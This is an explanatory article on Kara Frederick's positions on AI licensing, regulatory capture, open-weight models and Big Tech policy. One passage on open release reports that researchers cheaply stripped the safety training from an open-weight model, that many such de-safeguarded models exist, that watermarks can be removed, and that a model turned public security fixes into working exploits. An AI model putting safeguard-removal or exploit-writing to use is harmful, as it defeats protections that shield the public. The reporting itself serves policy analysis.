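# Kara Frederick on federal AI regulation and regulatory capture

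## Kara Frederick and the dispute over licensing AI

Kara Frederick is an American technology policy specialist who joined the White House staff in January 2025. She previously directed the Tech Policy Center at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, where she wrote and testified about artificial intelligence and the power of companies such as Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon, which she usually calls Big Tech. While she was there, Congress began to debate whether developers of the most powerful AI systems should need a federal license. Some conservatives saw a license as a way to hold large companies accountable, while others expected those companies to shape the terms and shut out their rivals.

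### From counterterrorism to technology policy

Frederick began her career in national security and spent six years as a counterterrorism analyst at the Defense Department, according to a biography from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, where she was a fellow. She deployed three times to Afghanistan to support special operations forces, briefed the assistant secretary of defense responsible for those forces, and acted as a liaison to the National Security Agency. She also worked as a senior intelligence analyst for a Naval Special Warfare command.

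Frederick next joined Facebook, where she helped create and lead the company's counterterrorism analysis program and ran a regional intelligence team at its headquarters in Menlo Park, California. She then moved to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank, where she studied digital surveillance, data privacy and illiberal uses of technology.

The Heritage Foundation (2021) announced in April 2021 that it had hired Frederick as a research fellow. Lora Ries ran its technology center at the time, so Frederick evidently became director some time after she arrived. ProPublica's *Kara Frederick*, a page built from her federal disclosure form, lists a single position for the whole period, director of the Tech Policy Center from May 2021 to January 2025.

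Frederick joined the White House as senior policy advisor to Stephen Miller, then deputy chief of staff for policy. The White House (2025) listed her under that title in its staff report to Congress for July 1, 2025, with the rank of special assistant to the president, the third tier of presidential aides. Miller became chief of staff in November 2026, and Caleb Orr is now deputy chief of staff for policy. Frederick appears to still work in that office as of December 2026, as a senior advisor on national security, but the official list confirms her title only for July 2025. Her job doesn't require Senate confirmation, so senators had no confirmation hearing at which to ask her views on regulating AI.

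### How a license can protect the companies it regulates

A licensing regime for AI requires developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain AI systems, and they can lose that permission later. Most laws let a company sell a product without prior approval, and the authorities step in if the product breaks a rule or hurts someone.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, traces licensing back to 1552 in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). That year the English Parliament began requiring licenses for alehouses to curb disorder in them. Wheeler takes from this history that a license excludes everyone who lacks one and places duties on everyone who has one. People who favor licensing AI tend to be thinking of the duties, while people who oppose it tend to be thinking of the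 exclusion.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers regulation to serve itself rather than the public. It can happen without bribery or even bad faith. A license can come to favor incumbents, the companies already established in a market, in ordinary ways, most obviously through cost.

Suppose every applicant for an AI license had to spend $5 million on testing, lawyers and paperwork. That would be 0.05% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, and 50% for a company with $10 million. The smaller company would also have to find the money before it could sell the product meant to cover the expense. The larger company might object to the rule but still benefit from it, if the rule removed competitors whose absence was worth more than $5 million a year.

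All of this depends on the cost being fixed. A fee of 0.05% of revenue would cost the small company only $5,000 and leave the two on roughly equal terms. A legislature can design a fee that way, but it has less control over the cost of the work, because checking whether a model gives useful help to someone building a weapon takes much the same effort whoever trained the model.

Companies can also influence a licensing agency more subtly, through their expertise. The agency has to specify which systems need a license and what tests they must pass. It will ask for advice from people who understand the most advanced models, many of whom work for the companies that make them. They may sincerely recommend the tests their own companies already run. Once the agency adopts those tests, the incumbents can comply at little extra cost, while a newcomer with a different design has to rebuild its process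 to match its competitors' practices.

Wheeler saw something like this at the FCC, which oversees more than three million licenses to use the radio spectrum. Broadcast licenses were supposed to prevent interference and promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. Over the years, he writes, the industry got those public duties weakened or removed. Licenses gave companies economic power, which they turned into political power and used to protect their licenses. He concludes that a license is "anti-competitive" and by its nature enriches incumbents.

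That testimony deserves weight because it comes from someone who ran the system, but it applies only partly to AI. Two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interfering, so a spectrum license has to exclude others. Nothing comparable limits the number of AI developers who could pass a safety test. An AI license might still exclude people through its cost or the choice of tests, but Congress could write one without capping the number of holders.

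Companies can also influence a regulator through its staff. A regulator needs people who understand the technology, and those it hires from the industry, as it often will, may bring their former employers' assumptions with them. Officials who hope to work for a large company later also have a reason not to antagonize it, while small companies with few jobs to offer lack this influence. Neither Wheeler nor the conservative critics of AI licensing discussed below rested their case on this mechanism, and having worked in the industry does not determine whose side an official will take. Frederick herself left Facebook and later joined a team that Heritage was expanding partly in response to what it called "Big Tech censorship."

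### The 2023 dispute

The dispute began with a proposal from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the incumbent that makes ChatGPT. Testifying before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023, he asked Congress to create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities." The agency would also enforce safety standards and could revoke licenses. Altman argued that it was needed because the technology could be dangerous, telling the senators that if it went wrong, "it can go quite wrong."

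Microsoft followed with its own blueprint, Axios reported in July 2023. It wanted a new agency to license "highly capable" foundation models, which are large models, trained on broad data, that developers can use to build many products. Microsoft conceded that nobody yet had a good definition of "highly capable" and suggested using computing power as the test until researchers found one. Experts told Axios that this was a poor substitute, since more computing power does not necessarily mean more risk.

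Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, attacked the idea in the week of the hearing. The group's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* is mostly an argument about cost. A "moat" is a barrier that keeps competitors away from an established business. The group argued that Altman could easily support licensing because OpenAI was already an incumbent with billions of dollars behind it. Compliance costs would discourage a start-up from entering the market.

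Altman's proposal addressed this by covering only systems above a certain scale. The group had anticipated that and argued that a start-up would then have a reason to stay small. Using the invented figures above, suppose a developer just below the line expects to make an extra $4 million by growing past it. If crossing the line requires a $5 million license, the developer loses $1 million that year by growing. A business with a longer horizon might pay anyway, and the effect also depends heavily on where Congress draws the line. If the license covered only models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, another $5 million would deter hardly anyone capable of building one. Americans for Prosperity did not estimate what a license would cost, so its argument shows that the incentive exists but not how large its effect would be.

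The group had another objection, which concerns government power more than regulatory capture. An agency that can withhold a license can use that threat to make a company do what officials want. The group asked whether the conservative search engine TUSK would get a license for GIPPR, its equivalent of ChatGPT. Regulatory capture requires companies to influence the regulator, but an agency could pressure companies in this way even if no incumbent had any influence over it, so a conservative could worry about either problem without worrying about the other.

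Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, disagreed with Americans for Prosperity about licensing but shared much of its suspicion of large companies. His framework for AI legislation called for licensing, an idea he had discussed with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Hawley told Axios that he had in mind something closer to disclosure, with "some guardrails in order to get the license." He did not want a regime "that only the major corporate players can comply with," because that would defeat the purpose. His larger fear was that AI would shift power to corporations that were already too big.

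So Hawley accepted the objection about cost and treated it as a problem to solve in the license's design. It is unclear whether that design can work. Disclosure is cheaper than extensive testing, which helps small companies, but a license that requires little more than disclosure gives the government less assurance that a model is safe. Blumenthal said there was a way to let companies with fewer resources comply, but did not say what it was.

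The large companies did not agree among themselves either. IBM, whose chief privacy and trust officer had testified beside Altman, warned that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle" and wanted every existing agency to handle AI in its own field. Google also preferred existing agencies to a new one. Their positions are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the capture argument, in which licensing benefits every incumbent. Licensing may favor only some incumbents, such as those already building the most advanced models, or some companies may have disliked the burden more than they valued the protection. Paul Barrett of New York University was suspicious of the industry's enthusiasm for a different reason, because he expected companies to welcome regulation in general and then find fault with each actual bill, as they had with social media.

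Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, had more to lose from licensing. A license holder must answer for the system, and that person or company is hard to identify once thousands of people have copied and altered a model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called Meta's open model LLaMA the "canary in the coal mine." Ben Brooks, who led public policy at Stability AI, an open-model developer, feared a regulatory line that would let "a handful of firms" continue advanced research while everyone else struggled to take part. He wanted the government to first fund work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology on better ways to measure risk.

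### What licensing has going for it

Altman's interest in the outcome does not make his argument wrong. Americans for Prosperity pointed out that four federal agencies had already promised to apply existing law to AI, and Wheeler agrees that fraud and discrimination are illegal whether or not a computer commits them. But those laws are mostly enforced after the harm is done. That is tolerable when a court can order compensation, but much less so if a model could help someone cause a disaster that no court could undo. The risk of such a disaster is a real argument for checking models before release. Licensing also gives the regulator a penalty that a wealthy company can't simply absorb, because a company that loses its license has to stop the licensed work.

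Microsoft's version was meant to cover only the small number of models at the frontier, so most small companies would never have had to apply for a license. But Wheeler argues that people who want to misuse AI can turn to free open models that fall below the threshold. He compares this to pirate radio. During his time at the FCC, the agency shut down a station that consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Extending the license to open models would bring back the cost problem and be hard to enforce.

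Wheeler would keep the safety standards and the dedicated agency from Altman's plan but drop the license. The standards would apply to everyone and would limit a product's effects without dictating its design. His example is the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo, which gave off a weak radio signal and so had to meet FCC limits on interference, although the FCC did not tell the manufacturer how to build it. This approach removes the exclusive permit, but companies could still influence regulation through their expertise, because Wheeler wants industry to help write the standards alongside government and civil society. An incumbent could still push for rules that suit it.

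Some opponents of licensing, such as Wheeler, wanted a powerful new regulator, while others, such as Americans for Prosperity, wanted no new rules for the time being. Hostility to Big Tech led Hawley, a conservative, toward licensing. Frederick's politics and employer therefore don't reliably show where she stood. She published her AI proposals in October 2023, five months after Altman testified, in an article that mentions neither licensing nor regulatory capture.

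## What she proposed for AI in her 2023 writing

Frederick wrote the October article with Jake Denton, a research associate at her center, after President Biden promised to work with "our competitors" to use AI for good. In *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI*, Frederick and Denton (2023) replied that working with China would let the Chinese Communist Party write the rules for the technology. They pointed to a data system that flags people in Xinjiang for detention and to software that can pick out individual voices on phone calls. They put the number of Chinese surveillance relationships abroad at 296, in 96 countries. They saw no basis for cooperation on AI between governments that want such different things from it.

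They also argued that American help with AI development could strengthen the Chinese armed forces, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" steers civilian technology toward military goals. This is a good reason to avoid joint research but a weaker reason to avoid talks about safety. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons without sharing designs or values, and governments could try to limit military AI in the same way. Frederick and Denton did not distinguish between agreeing on limits and developing the technology together.

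As an alternative, they wanted the United States to play a larger part in international standards bodies. They also wanted American companies to release some of their AI technology openly, and the government to promote explainable AI, methods that show people how a system arrived at its output.

Frederick took the ideas about open release and explainability to the Senate a month later. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, was holding a series of private forums on AI. The fifth, on elections and democracy, took place on November 8, 2023 (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists Frederick among the attendees. In her written statement, she warned about forged recordings, automated phishing and propaganda aimed at narrow groups of voters. She imagined hackers taking over an official government account and posting AI-generated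 images of a fake terrorist attack while people were voting.

She submitted the statement in a personal capacity, so it is not evidence of Heritage's position. Much of it was several years old. She explains in footnotes that "whole portions" came from the October article and from two reports she had written at CNAS. In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), for example, she and five co-authors predicted that deepfakes would probably be able to fool untrained people within five years. She reused the wording in her 2023 statement but said that deepfakes could now do this.

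### What the measures would require

Standards bodies write technical specifications that manufacturers in many countries follow. The article urges the United States to assert itself more in these bodies, without specifying an agency or a law. Frederick (2020) had been more specific in *Democracy by Design*, where she asked the commerce secretary for a federal plan on standards for surveillance technology, and asked Congress and the White House to expand support for standards organizations. She also wanted the government to help American industry take part. That could counter Chinese influence, but it would also let large companies use their expertise to shape rules, since they can spare engineers for committee work more easily than start-ups can. Frederick did not discuss that risk.

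The proposal on explainability comes closest to a request for legislation. Frederick and Denton called on the government, "and especially Congress," to do everything in its power to promote explainable AI. Congress could fund research, have federal agencies buy only systems that meet some standard of explainability, or require explanations by law. Frederick and Denton did not choose among these options, which would place very different burdens on developers.

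They wanted the people affected by AI systems to be able to audit those systems. The Senate statement adds that "comprehensive system audits" could reveal, for instance, that a developer had trained a model on sensitive personal data without authorization. To discover that, an auditor would need the training records as well as an explanation of the model's outputs. A bank might explain why its model rejected a loan applicant without revealing anything about the data behind the model. Frederick did not say who would carry out the audits or pay for them. If Congress required audits of every developer, the audits could impose the kind of fixed cost that opponents of licensing objected to.

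Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a more specific proposal than Frederick's at a later forum in the series. Miller reported that Rudin wanted a law against using "black box" models, whose workings people cannot follow, in high-stakes decisions, except where nobody could build an equally accurate model that people could understand. Rudin specified a legal duty, the uses it covers and an exception, all of which Frederick left to Congress.

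For political campaigns, Frederick wanted to "push for appropriate transparency," and gave labels and watermarks as examples. A label tells the viewer that AI made or altered something, while a watermark is a signal in the content that software can often detect even when a person cannot. Senators were already considering a bill that would require a disclaimer on political ads containing AI-generated images or video, but Frederick did not mention it. Meta announced its own disclosure rule for ads on the day of the forum. Frederick's wording would fit either a law or a voluntary rule.

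Others at the forum had doubts about both tools. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that a mandate might cover an ad merely because its captions were generated automatically. Amy Cohen, who led the association of state election directors, wanted a mark that people could read without technical knowledge. Under Frederick's word "appropriate," a legislature could exempt captions, but it would still have to define what counts as AI-generated.

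She also called for AI tools to detect, analyze and disrupt disinformation, without saying whether companies or the government should build them. Such tools can make a lot of mistakes. If 1% of a million posts are false and a tool judges true and false posts alike correctly 80% of the time, it would catch 8,000 of the 10,000 false posts but also flag 198,000 true ones.

Frederick had been more cautious about this in 2018. The part of the CNAS report that she credits to herself notes that people disagree about what is true, so filtering requires judgment and a human should stay involved. It also concedes that technical tools can slow disinformation but not eradicate it. She left those warnings out in 2023, although they bear directly on conservative complaints about censorship by Big Tech, since whoever runs the tool has to decide what counts as disinformation.

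Her remaining proposal, privacy by design, asked technology companies to invest in encryption and in federated learning, which trains a model across many people's devices without collecting their raw data in one place. She also recommended differential privacy, which she described as withholding some identifying information while sharing less personal data. Computer scientists use the term for a stricter guarantee, in which a system adds enough random noise to its results that they would look nearly the same with or without any one person's data. The difference matters because outsiders can sometimes identify people in a dataset that no longer contains their names.

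This passage comes almost word for word from Frederick's 2020 report, which also called for a federal privacy law that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. The 2023 statement keeps the advice to companies but drops the call for a law. She may not have changed her mind, since a short statement about elections was an odd place to argue for a general privacy law.

Neither the article nor the Senate statement mentions licensing or regulatory capture, or proposes a new agency. Their subjects were China and elections, so the omissions are weak evidence of her view on licensing. She had raised a related concern in 2018, when she wrote that AI could concentrate influence over information in a few media platforms, but that concern was about companies' power over the public, not over a regulator.

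### The argument for open release

Open release matters most to the licensing dispute because developers of open-weight models had so much to lose from licensing. In the article, Frederick asks American companies to open "elements" of their AI technology, while in the statement she asks for a commitment to open "certain foundation models." An element might be some code or a small version of a model, which is much less than a whole foundation model. She did not say which models would qualify, and she did not propose compulsory release in either text.

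Her example both times was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in a smaller version in 2019. In 2020 she had cited the same model as an example of "responsible release," because OpenAI published it in stages. Releasing weaker versions first lets a developer see how people use them before it releases stronger ones. The example therefore supports caution at least as well as it supports openness.

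Frederick argued that open release would help people find and fix malicious uses and would help establish American technology before China could "ship and standardize" its own. She did not argue that it would keep incumbents in check, though others did. At a forum later on the same day as hers, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that open source could foster competition. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation suspected that some of those attacking open source were acting out of self-interest.

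Her first reason is partly right. Outside researchers can examine an open model in ways they can't examine a closed one, so they may find problems that its developer missed. But those problems are harder to fix in an open model. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can correct it for everyone at once and cut off a customer who misuses it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people who downloaded the old one can keep using it.

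They can also remove its safeguards, often cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, Meta's open-weight model, for less than $200 in computing costs. Attackers may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that thousands of open-weight text models with deliberately disabled safeguards already exist.

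This also creates a conflict between two of Frederick's proposals. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove the developer's watermark, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). A law could still require a campaign to label its ads, because the authorities know who the campaign is. It would do much less about anonymous propagandists abroad, one of Frederick's main worries.

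The largest models are harder to misuse because they are expensive to run. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would need 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. According to the same framework, the risk from such models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. That should reassure people who fear lone criminals, but a foreign government planning to interfere in an election could afford the hardware.

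A developer can also weaken a model's dangerous skills before releasing it. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reducing its ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account of the process unusually frank for a product launch. The precaution should make misuse harder, but somebody with enough data and computing power could train the skill back in. Attackers may not need this model either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them in an update.

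These risks do not settle the case against open release. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it wanted the government to be able to act if that changed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating that as proof of safety. The lack of such misuse so far offers some reassurance about the models already available, but much less about stronger ones. Frederick's limit to "certain" models could allow for that difference only with a test for deciding which ones to hold back, and she did not propose one.

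Her second reason, getting ahead of China, looks more urgent now than it did in 2023. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long ago a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. American open models have been closer to the frontier before. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days at its release in 2024, while Ergo trailed by 175 days at its release.

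The index measures ability rather than adoption, and a technology becomes a standard when enough people build on it. Still, a developer who wants the most capable downloadable model now has a reason to choose a Chinese one. Frederick had presented openness as an American value that would set the country's technology apart from China's, but a Chinese company is ahead in this part of the market.

American companies could change that quickly. In Raschka's comparison, Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Releasing Claude Fable 5.2's weights would put the United States in the lead, but it would also give them to Chinese developers and the Chinese military. Frederick and Denton opposed joint development because it might help that military, and they did not explain why open release would be safer. Companies could limit the danger by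 releasing only their weaker models, as OpenAI first did with GPT-2, but developers would then have less reason to choose American models over Chinese ones.

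## Her testimony and Heritage work on technology companies and government

Frederick left most details of AI regulation to Congress but was much more specific about social media. Between 2021 and 2024, she called for new grounds to sue platforms, regular reports to federal regulators and tougher antitrust enforcement. She believed the largest companies mistreated conservatives and children, and that government officials were using those companies to silence lawful speech.

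### Section 230 and political bias

In *Holding Big Tech Accountable*, Frederick (2021) asked a House subcommittee to narrow Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from most liability for what users post and for moderating it. Testifying in a personal capacity, she argued that Big Tech was abusing a privilege that no other political actor had.

One of her main examples was Parler, a Twitter rival popular with conservatives. After the January 2021 Capitol riot, Google and Apple removed Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it, which took it offline. She also cited the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog group, which had counted 53 cases of Twitter and Facebook censoring Republican members of Congress for every case involving a Democrat. She pointed as well to leaked documents showing that Facebook had used two internal tools that reduced traffic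 to right-wing sites.

The Parler case shows that a few companies could shut down a competitor, whatever their motive. The 53-to-1 ratio is weaker evidence. If one party's members broke a neutral rule ten times as often as the other's, fair enforcement would produce a ten-to-one ratio, so the count means little without a measure of how each side behaved. The leaked documents are more persuasive because they came from Facebook. Its researchers estimated that Breitbart would get 20% more traffic without the tools. This shows that the company knew which outlets were losing readers, though it doesn't prove that Facebook meant to hurt conservatives.

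Section 230 lets a platform remove posts in good faith if it considers them obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable." Frederick wanted Congress to strike the last phrase and withdraw immunity from companies that censored users for their political views. She also asked for a sunset clause that would make Congress revisit the law at least every seven years.

Losing immunity would not make a removal illegal, so a user would still need grounds to sue. Frederick suggested fraud or breach of contract. A company that advertised itself as politically neutral and then removed posts for their politics would have broken its word. A company could avoid much of that risk by no longer promising neutrality.

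She also warned Congress not to push companies to remove more "misinformation," because whoever defined the term would control what people could say. She noted that platforms had suppressed the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory and later allowed people to discuss it.

### Pressure from officials

Because the First Amendment restricts the government but private platforms can generally remove lawful posts, officials who want a post removed may informally pressure the platform, a practice known as jawboning. In the Heritage report *Combating Big Tech's Totalitarianism* (2022), Frederick described a "growing symbiosis" between technology companies and the government. In July 2021, the White House press secretary said that the administration was "flagging problematic posts for Facebook." Within a month, by Frederick's account, Facebook had removed 12 people whom the White House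 blamed for most of the anti-vaccine misinformation on the platform.

Frederick argued that a company doing the government's bidding acts as its agent, so the removals might violate the First Amendment. The timing fits her explanation, but Facebook could also have concluded on its own that those people had broken its rules. She proposed barring officials from pressing platforms to remove protected speech and denying legal immunity to those who did it anyway, so that they could be sued personally. Courts would still have to decide when a tip or public criticism becomes pressure.

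Frederick and Cochrane (2024) addressed that question in *Is FBI Still Colluding With Big Tech to Interfere in Our Elections?*, published eight days before the 2024 presidential election. They wrote that the FBI had known since November 2019 that a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter was authentic. The bureau still warned platforms repeatedly in 2020 to expect a "hack and leak operation." That October, Facebook and Twitter suppressed a New York Post story about the laptop as likely Russian disinformation.

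Their other main example is from 2022, when Ukraine's security service sent the FBI lists of accounts it accused of spreading Russian disinformation. The FBI forwarded the lists to Facebook, Google and other platforms, which removed some of the content. The lists included verified American users and even the State Department's Russian-language Instagram account. This is good evidence that the FBI was careless, since a basic check should have caught the department's account, but it doesn't show that the FBI set out to censor Americans.

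The article also reports the FBI's denials. Elvis Chan, the agent who was its main contact with the platforms, denied that the bureau had urged them to change their policies on hacked material but admitted that it had repeatedly asked whether they had. Other officials told the Justice Department's inspector general that the bureau acted on intelligence about specific foreign actors. Its written procedures required agents to have credible facts tying an account to a foreign actor before flagging it, and to make clear that the platform did not have to act. Frederick and Cochrane objected that the procedures lacked "any real oversight or transparency."

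Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, partly supported this account in a letter to the House Judiciary Committee in August 2024. He wrote that Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove posts about COVID-19, and that the FBI had warned the company about Russian disinformation before it limited the laptop story. But he wrote that Meta itself had made the decisions to remove content. George Mason University's *Kara Frederick in the News* lists a Fox Business interview with Frederick from two days later, whose headline calls the letter a "confession" and quotes her as saying that censorship was "full steam ahead."

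The Supreme Court considered jawboning that summer in *Murthy v. Missouri*, in which two states and five social media users had sued federal officials for pressuring platforms to censor them. On June 26, 2024, the Court ruled against them six to three because they lacked standing, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*. They wanted an injunction, a court order that controls what officials do next, so they had to show that the officials would probably harm them in the future. The majority thought the plaintiffs had mostly failed to connect even past removals to particular officials, and it did not decide whether anyone had violated the First Amendment. The three dissenters did address that question and sided with at least one of the plaintiffs, National Review reported.

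Frederick and Cochrane wrote that the Court had "punted," a fair description of a ruling on standing. They less fairly quoted the trial judge, Terry Doughty, as calling the affair the "most massive attack against free speech" in American history. Doughty had written that the case "arguably" involved such an attack "if the allegations made by Plaintiffs are true."

Frederick had also told Fox News on July 4 that the Court "kicked the can" on its Big Tech rulings. She may have been thinking partly of the challenges to Florida and Texas laws against social media censorship, which the justices had sent back to lower courts three days earlier, as the Heritage Foundation's *Heritage Tech Expert Reacts to SCOTUS Ruling* (2024) noted.

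Her opponents saw *Murthy* as a defeat for the whole theory of collusion. NYU Stern's *A Biden Administration Supreme Court Victory* (2024) called it a blow against conspiracy theories, while acknowledging that the decision formally rested on standing. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary accused the plaintiffs of having "cherry picked" language. The ruling doesn't settle the constitutional question, but it exposes a weakness in Frederick's case, because when officials had asked for a removal, she too tended to infer that they had caused it.

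### Antitrust and TikTok

American courts usually judge antitrust cases by whether a company's conduct harms consumers, most obviously through higher prices. That test is harder to apply to free services such as Google's search engine. In her 2022 report, Frederick wanted the law to also count exploiting consumers' data and limiting their access to political speech as harms.

The report upset some of Heritage's usual allies. The Cato Institute accused Frederick of retreating from conservative principles, and the National Taxpayers Union said antitrust should stick to economic harm. The Week's *The empty conservative panic over Big Tech* (2022) pointed out that in December 2020 Heritage itself had recommended against using antitrust in this way. The argument for sticking to economic harm is especially strong for political speech. If access to such speech counted in an antitrust case, officials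 reviewing a merger could demand changes to a company's moderation policies, which would give them a new way to apply the pressure Frederick wanted to stop. Data collection is a safer basis for an antitrust case, since a free service that takes more data from its users has in a sense raised its price.

Later that year, *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring* (Ellis and Frederick 2022) defended two antitrust bills. One would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products, and the other would have forced Apple and Google to allow competing app stores. Former national security officials had warned that such bills would help China and expose Americans to cyberattacks. Ellis and Frederick called these arguments self-serving and cited a Politico report that all 12 signers of one letter had ties to Big Tech.

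This is the closest Frederick's Heritage work comes to an argument about regulatory capture, because it describes incumbents using a public concern to shape the law in their favor. But the signers' ties don't show that they were wrong. Ellis also had an interest, which the paper disclosed, as general counsel of Rumble, a video platform then suing Google. ITIF's *Open Letter to Speaker Pelosi and Minority Leader McCarthy* (2022) made the opposing case, arguing that critics were wrong to assume platforms almost never prioritize national security.

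The paper's better arguments concern the bills themselves. One bill excluded companies controlled by foreign adversaries from its protections, and both allowed security measures that treated everyone alike. Apple already let Mac users install software from outside its store and still advertised Macs as secure.

Ellis and Frederick also expected new companies, such as the military AI developers Anduril and Shield AI, to innovate more than established ones. They relied on a 1962 argument by the economist Kenneth Arrow. For example, an incumbent earning $10 million from a product would gain only $2 million by replacing it with one that earns $12 million, while a newcomer would gain the full $12 million. The argument is weaker when the incumbent expects a competitor to introduce the better product anyway, because it could lose the original $10 million by waiting.

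In March 2024, the Justice Department sued Apple, alleging that it had illegally maintained a smartphone monopoly. Heritage's technology center applauded the suit and quoted Frederick in its statement, according to the George Mason list. The 2022 paper criticized Apple's 30% commission on in-app purchases and its dependence on China, which suggests why she would have welcomed the suit. Unlike the two bills, which would have set new rules in advance, the lawsuit required the government to prove that Apple had broken existing law.

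She also supported the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. That March, Fox Business used the words "slam dunk" national security case in the headline of an interview with her. She was concerned that ByteDance's employees in China could reach Americans' data and that Chinese law could compel the company to cooperate with the state. This argument is more specific than the security argument she rejected in Apple's case because it rests on who controls the company. A ban would also have benefited Meta and Google by removing a major competitor, which she did not discuss in her April 2024 testimony.

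### Privacy and children

That testimony was about the weakness of American privacy law. Frederick (2024), in *Testimony before Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce*, asked for a federal law that would let companies share a person's data with a third party only if that person had opted in. She argued that this would also close a gap in any TikTok ban, because tracking tools in other apps can send data to TikTok about people who have never used it.

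People could enforce the law themselves through a private right of action, which would set a minimum payment for each violation and cover their legal fees. The minimum matters because a loss of privacy is hard to price. At $100 per person, a company that wrongly shared the data of a million people would owe $100 million even if none of them could prove a financial loss. Frederick thought fines alone were too easy to ignore, and said YouTube had "easily" absorbed a $170 million penalty over children's data.

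She allowed for "possible exceptions" to the opt-in rule for law enforcement and national security agencies. Depending on how Congress wrote them, those exceptions could still let the government obtain companies' records, the outcome she feared most. Heritage Foundation's *ICYMI* (2024) quotes her as saying at the same hearing that private companies can violate people's rights just as the government can, and "often do so hand in glove."

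Her case for protecting children overstated some of the evidence. In 2021, she correctly reported that among teenage Instagram users who had suicidal thoughts, 6% traced them to the platform. In 2024, she applied the 6% to American teenage users in general. If one in ten users had such thoughts, the true share would be 0.6%. She also cited a study as proof that social media was "rewiring" children's brains. The study found an association between checking social media and changes in the brain, which could also have arisen because children whose brains were developing differently checked it more often.

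Tiber Creek Group's *Legislative Solutions to Protect Kids Online and Ensure Americans' Data Privacy Rights* (2024), a lobbying firm's summary of the hearing, records her support for two bills to protect children online. The Kids Online Safety Act would have given platforms new responsibilities for protecting children, including in product design. COPPA 2.0 would have extended children's privacy protections to teenagers. Frederick agreed that the bills protected children without shutting them out of the digital world.

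She also praised Florida's social media law as a model for age verification. Checking ages can require adults as well as children to hand over identity documents or submit to a face scan. She did not explain in her written testimony how to reconcile such checks with collecting less data.

In June 2024, she endorsed the American Privacy Rights Act, which would have limited companies to the data they needed for a product or another permitted purpose and banned targeted advertising to minors. In the Heritage Foundation's *Heritage Tech Experts Applaud American Privacy Rights Act* (2024), she describes data collection by companies such as Google and Meta as the root of "nearly every challenge we face as conservatives." The statement adds that the bill would make it harder for Big Tech to work with the government against citizens, since a company can't hand over data it never collected.

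The bill was also meant to replace many state privacy laws with one national standard. That is hard to reconcile with her 2022 report, in which she favored letting states make decisions about technology whenever feasible.

None of the three bills became law that year. The children's bills passed the Senate 91 to 3 but never reached a vote of the full House, according to Children and Screens. Hendrix (2025) reported in *US House Subcommittee Advances 18 Child Online Safety Bills* that a House subcommittee advanced new versions of the children's bills in December 2025. Another privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act, had a hearing in June 2026.

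### Whether her rules would favor incumbents

Frederick considered how regulation affects smaller companies. In 2021, she told Congress that changes to Section 230 should not "entrench a handful of companies" at their competitors' expense. In her 2022 report, she asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to look for subsidies and regulations that gave Big Tech special treatment. She also wrote that most of her recommendations were meant for the largest companies.

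The Section 230 reform was an exception. According to the report, it would apply to every online service the law covers, from small forums to Facebook. Legal costs that Facebook could easily afford could close a small forum or a new service like Parler.

In 2024, she called for detailed quarterly reports on how companies' algorithms affect users. She also raised the possibility of making companies reveal the algorithms' design if they chose to pay fines rather than comply. She said this stronger measure would need "carve-outs for smaller competitors and new entrants," but did not say how small a company would have to be to qualify. An exemption spares start-ups the initial cost, but it can also discourage a company from growing past the limit, as Americans for Prosperity argued about AI licenses.

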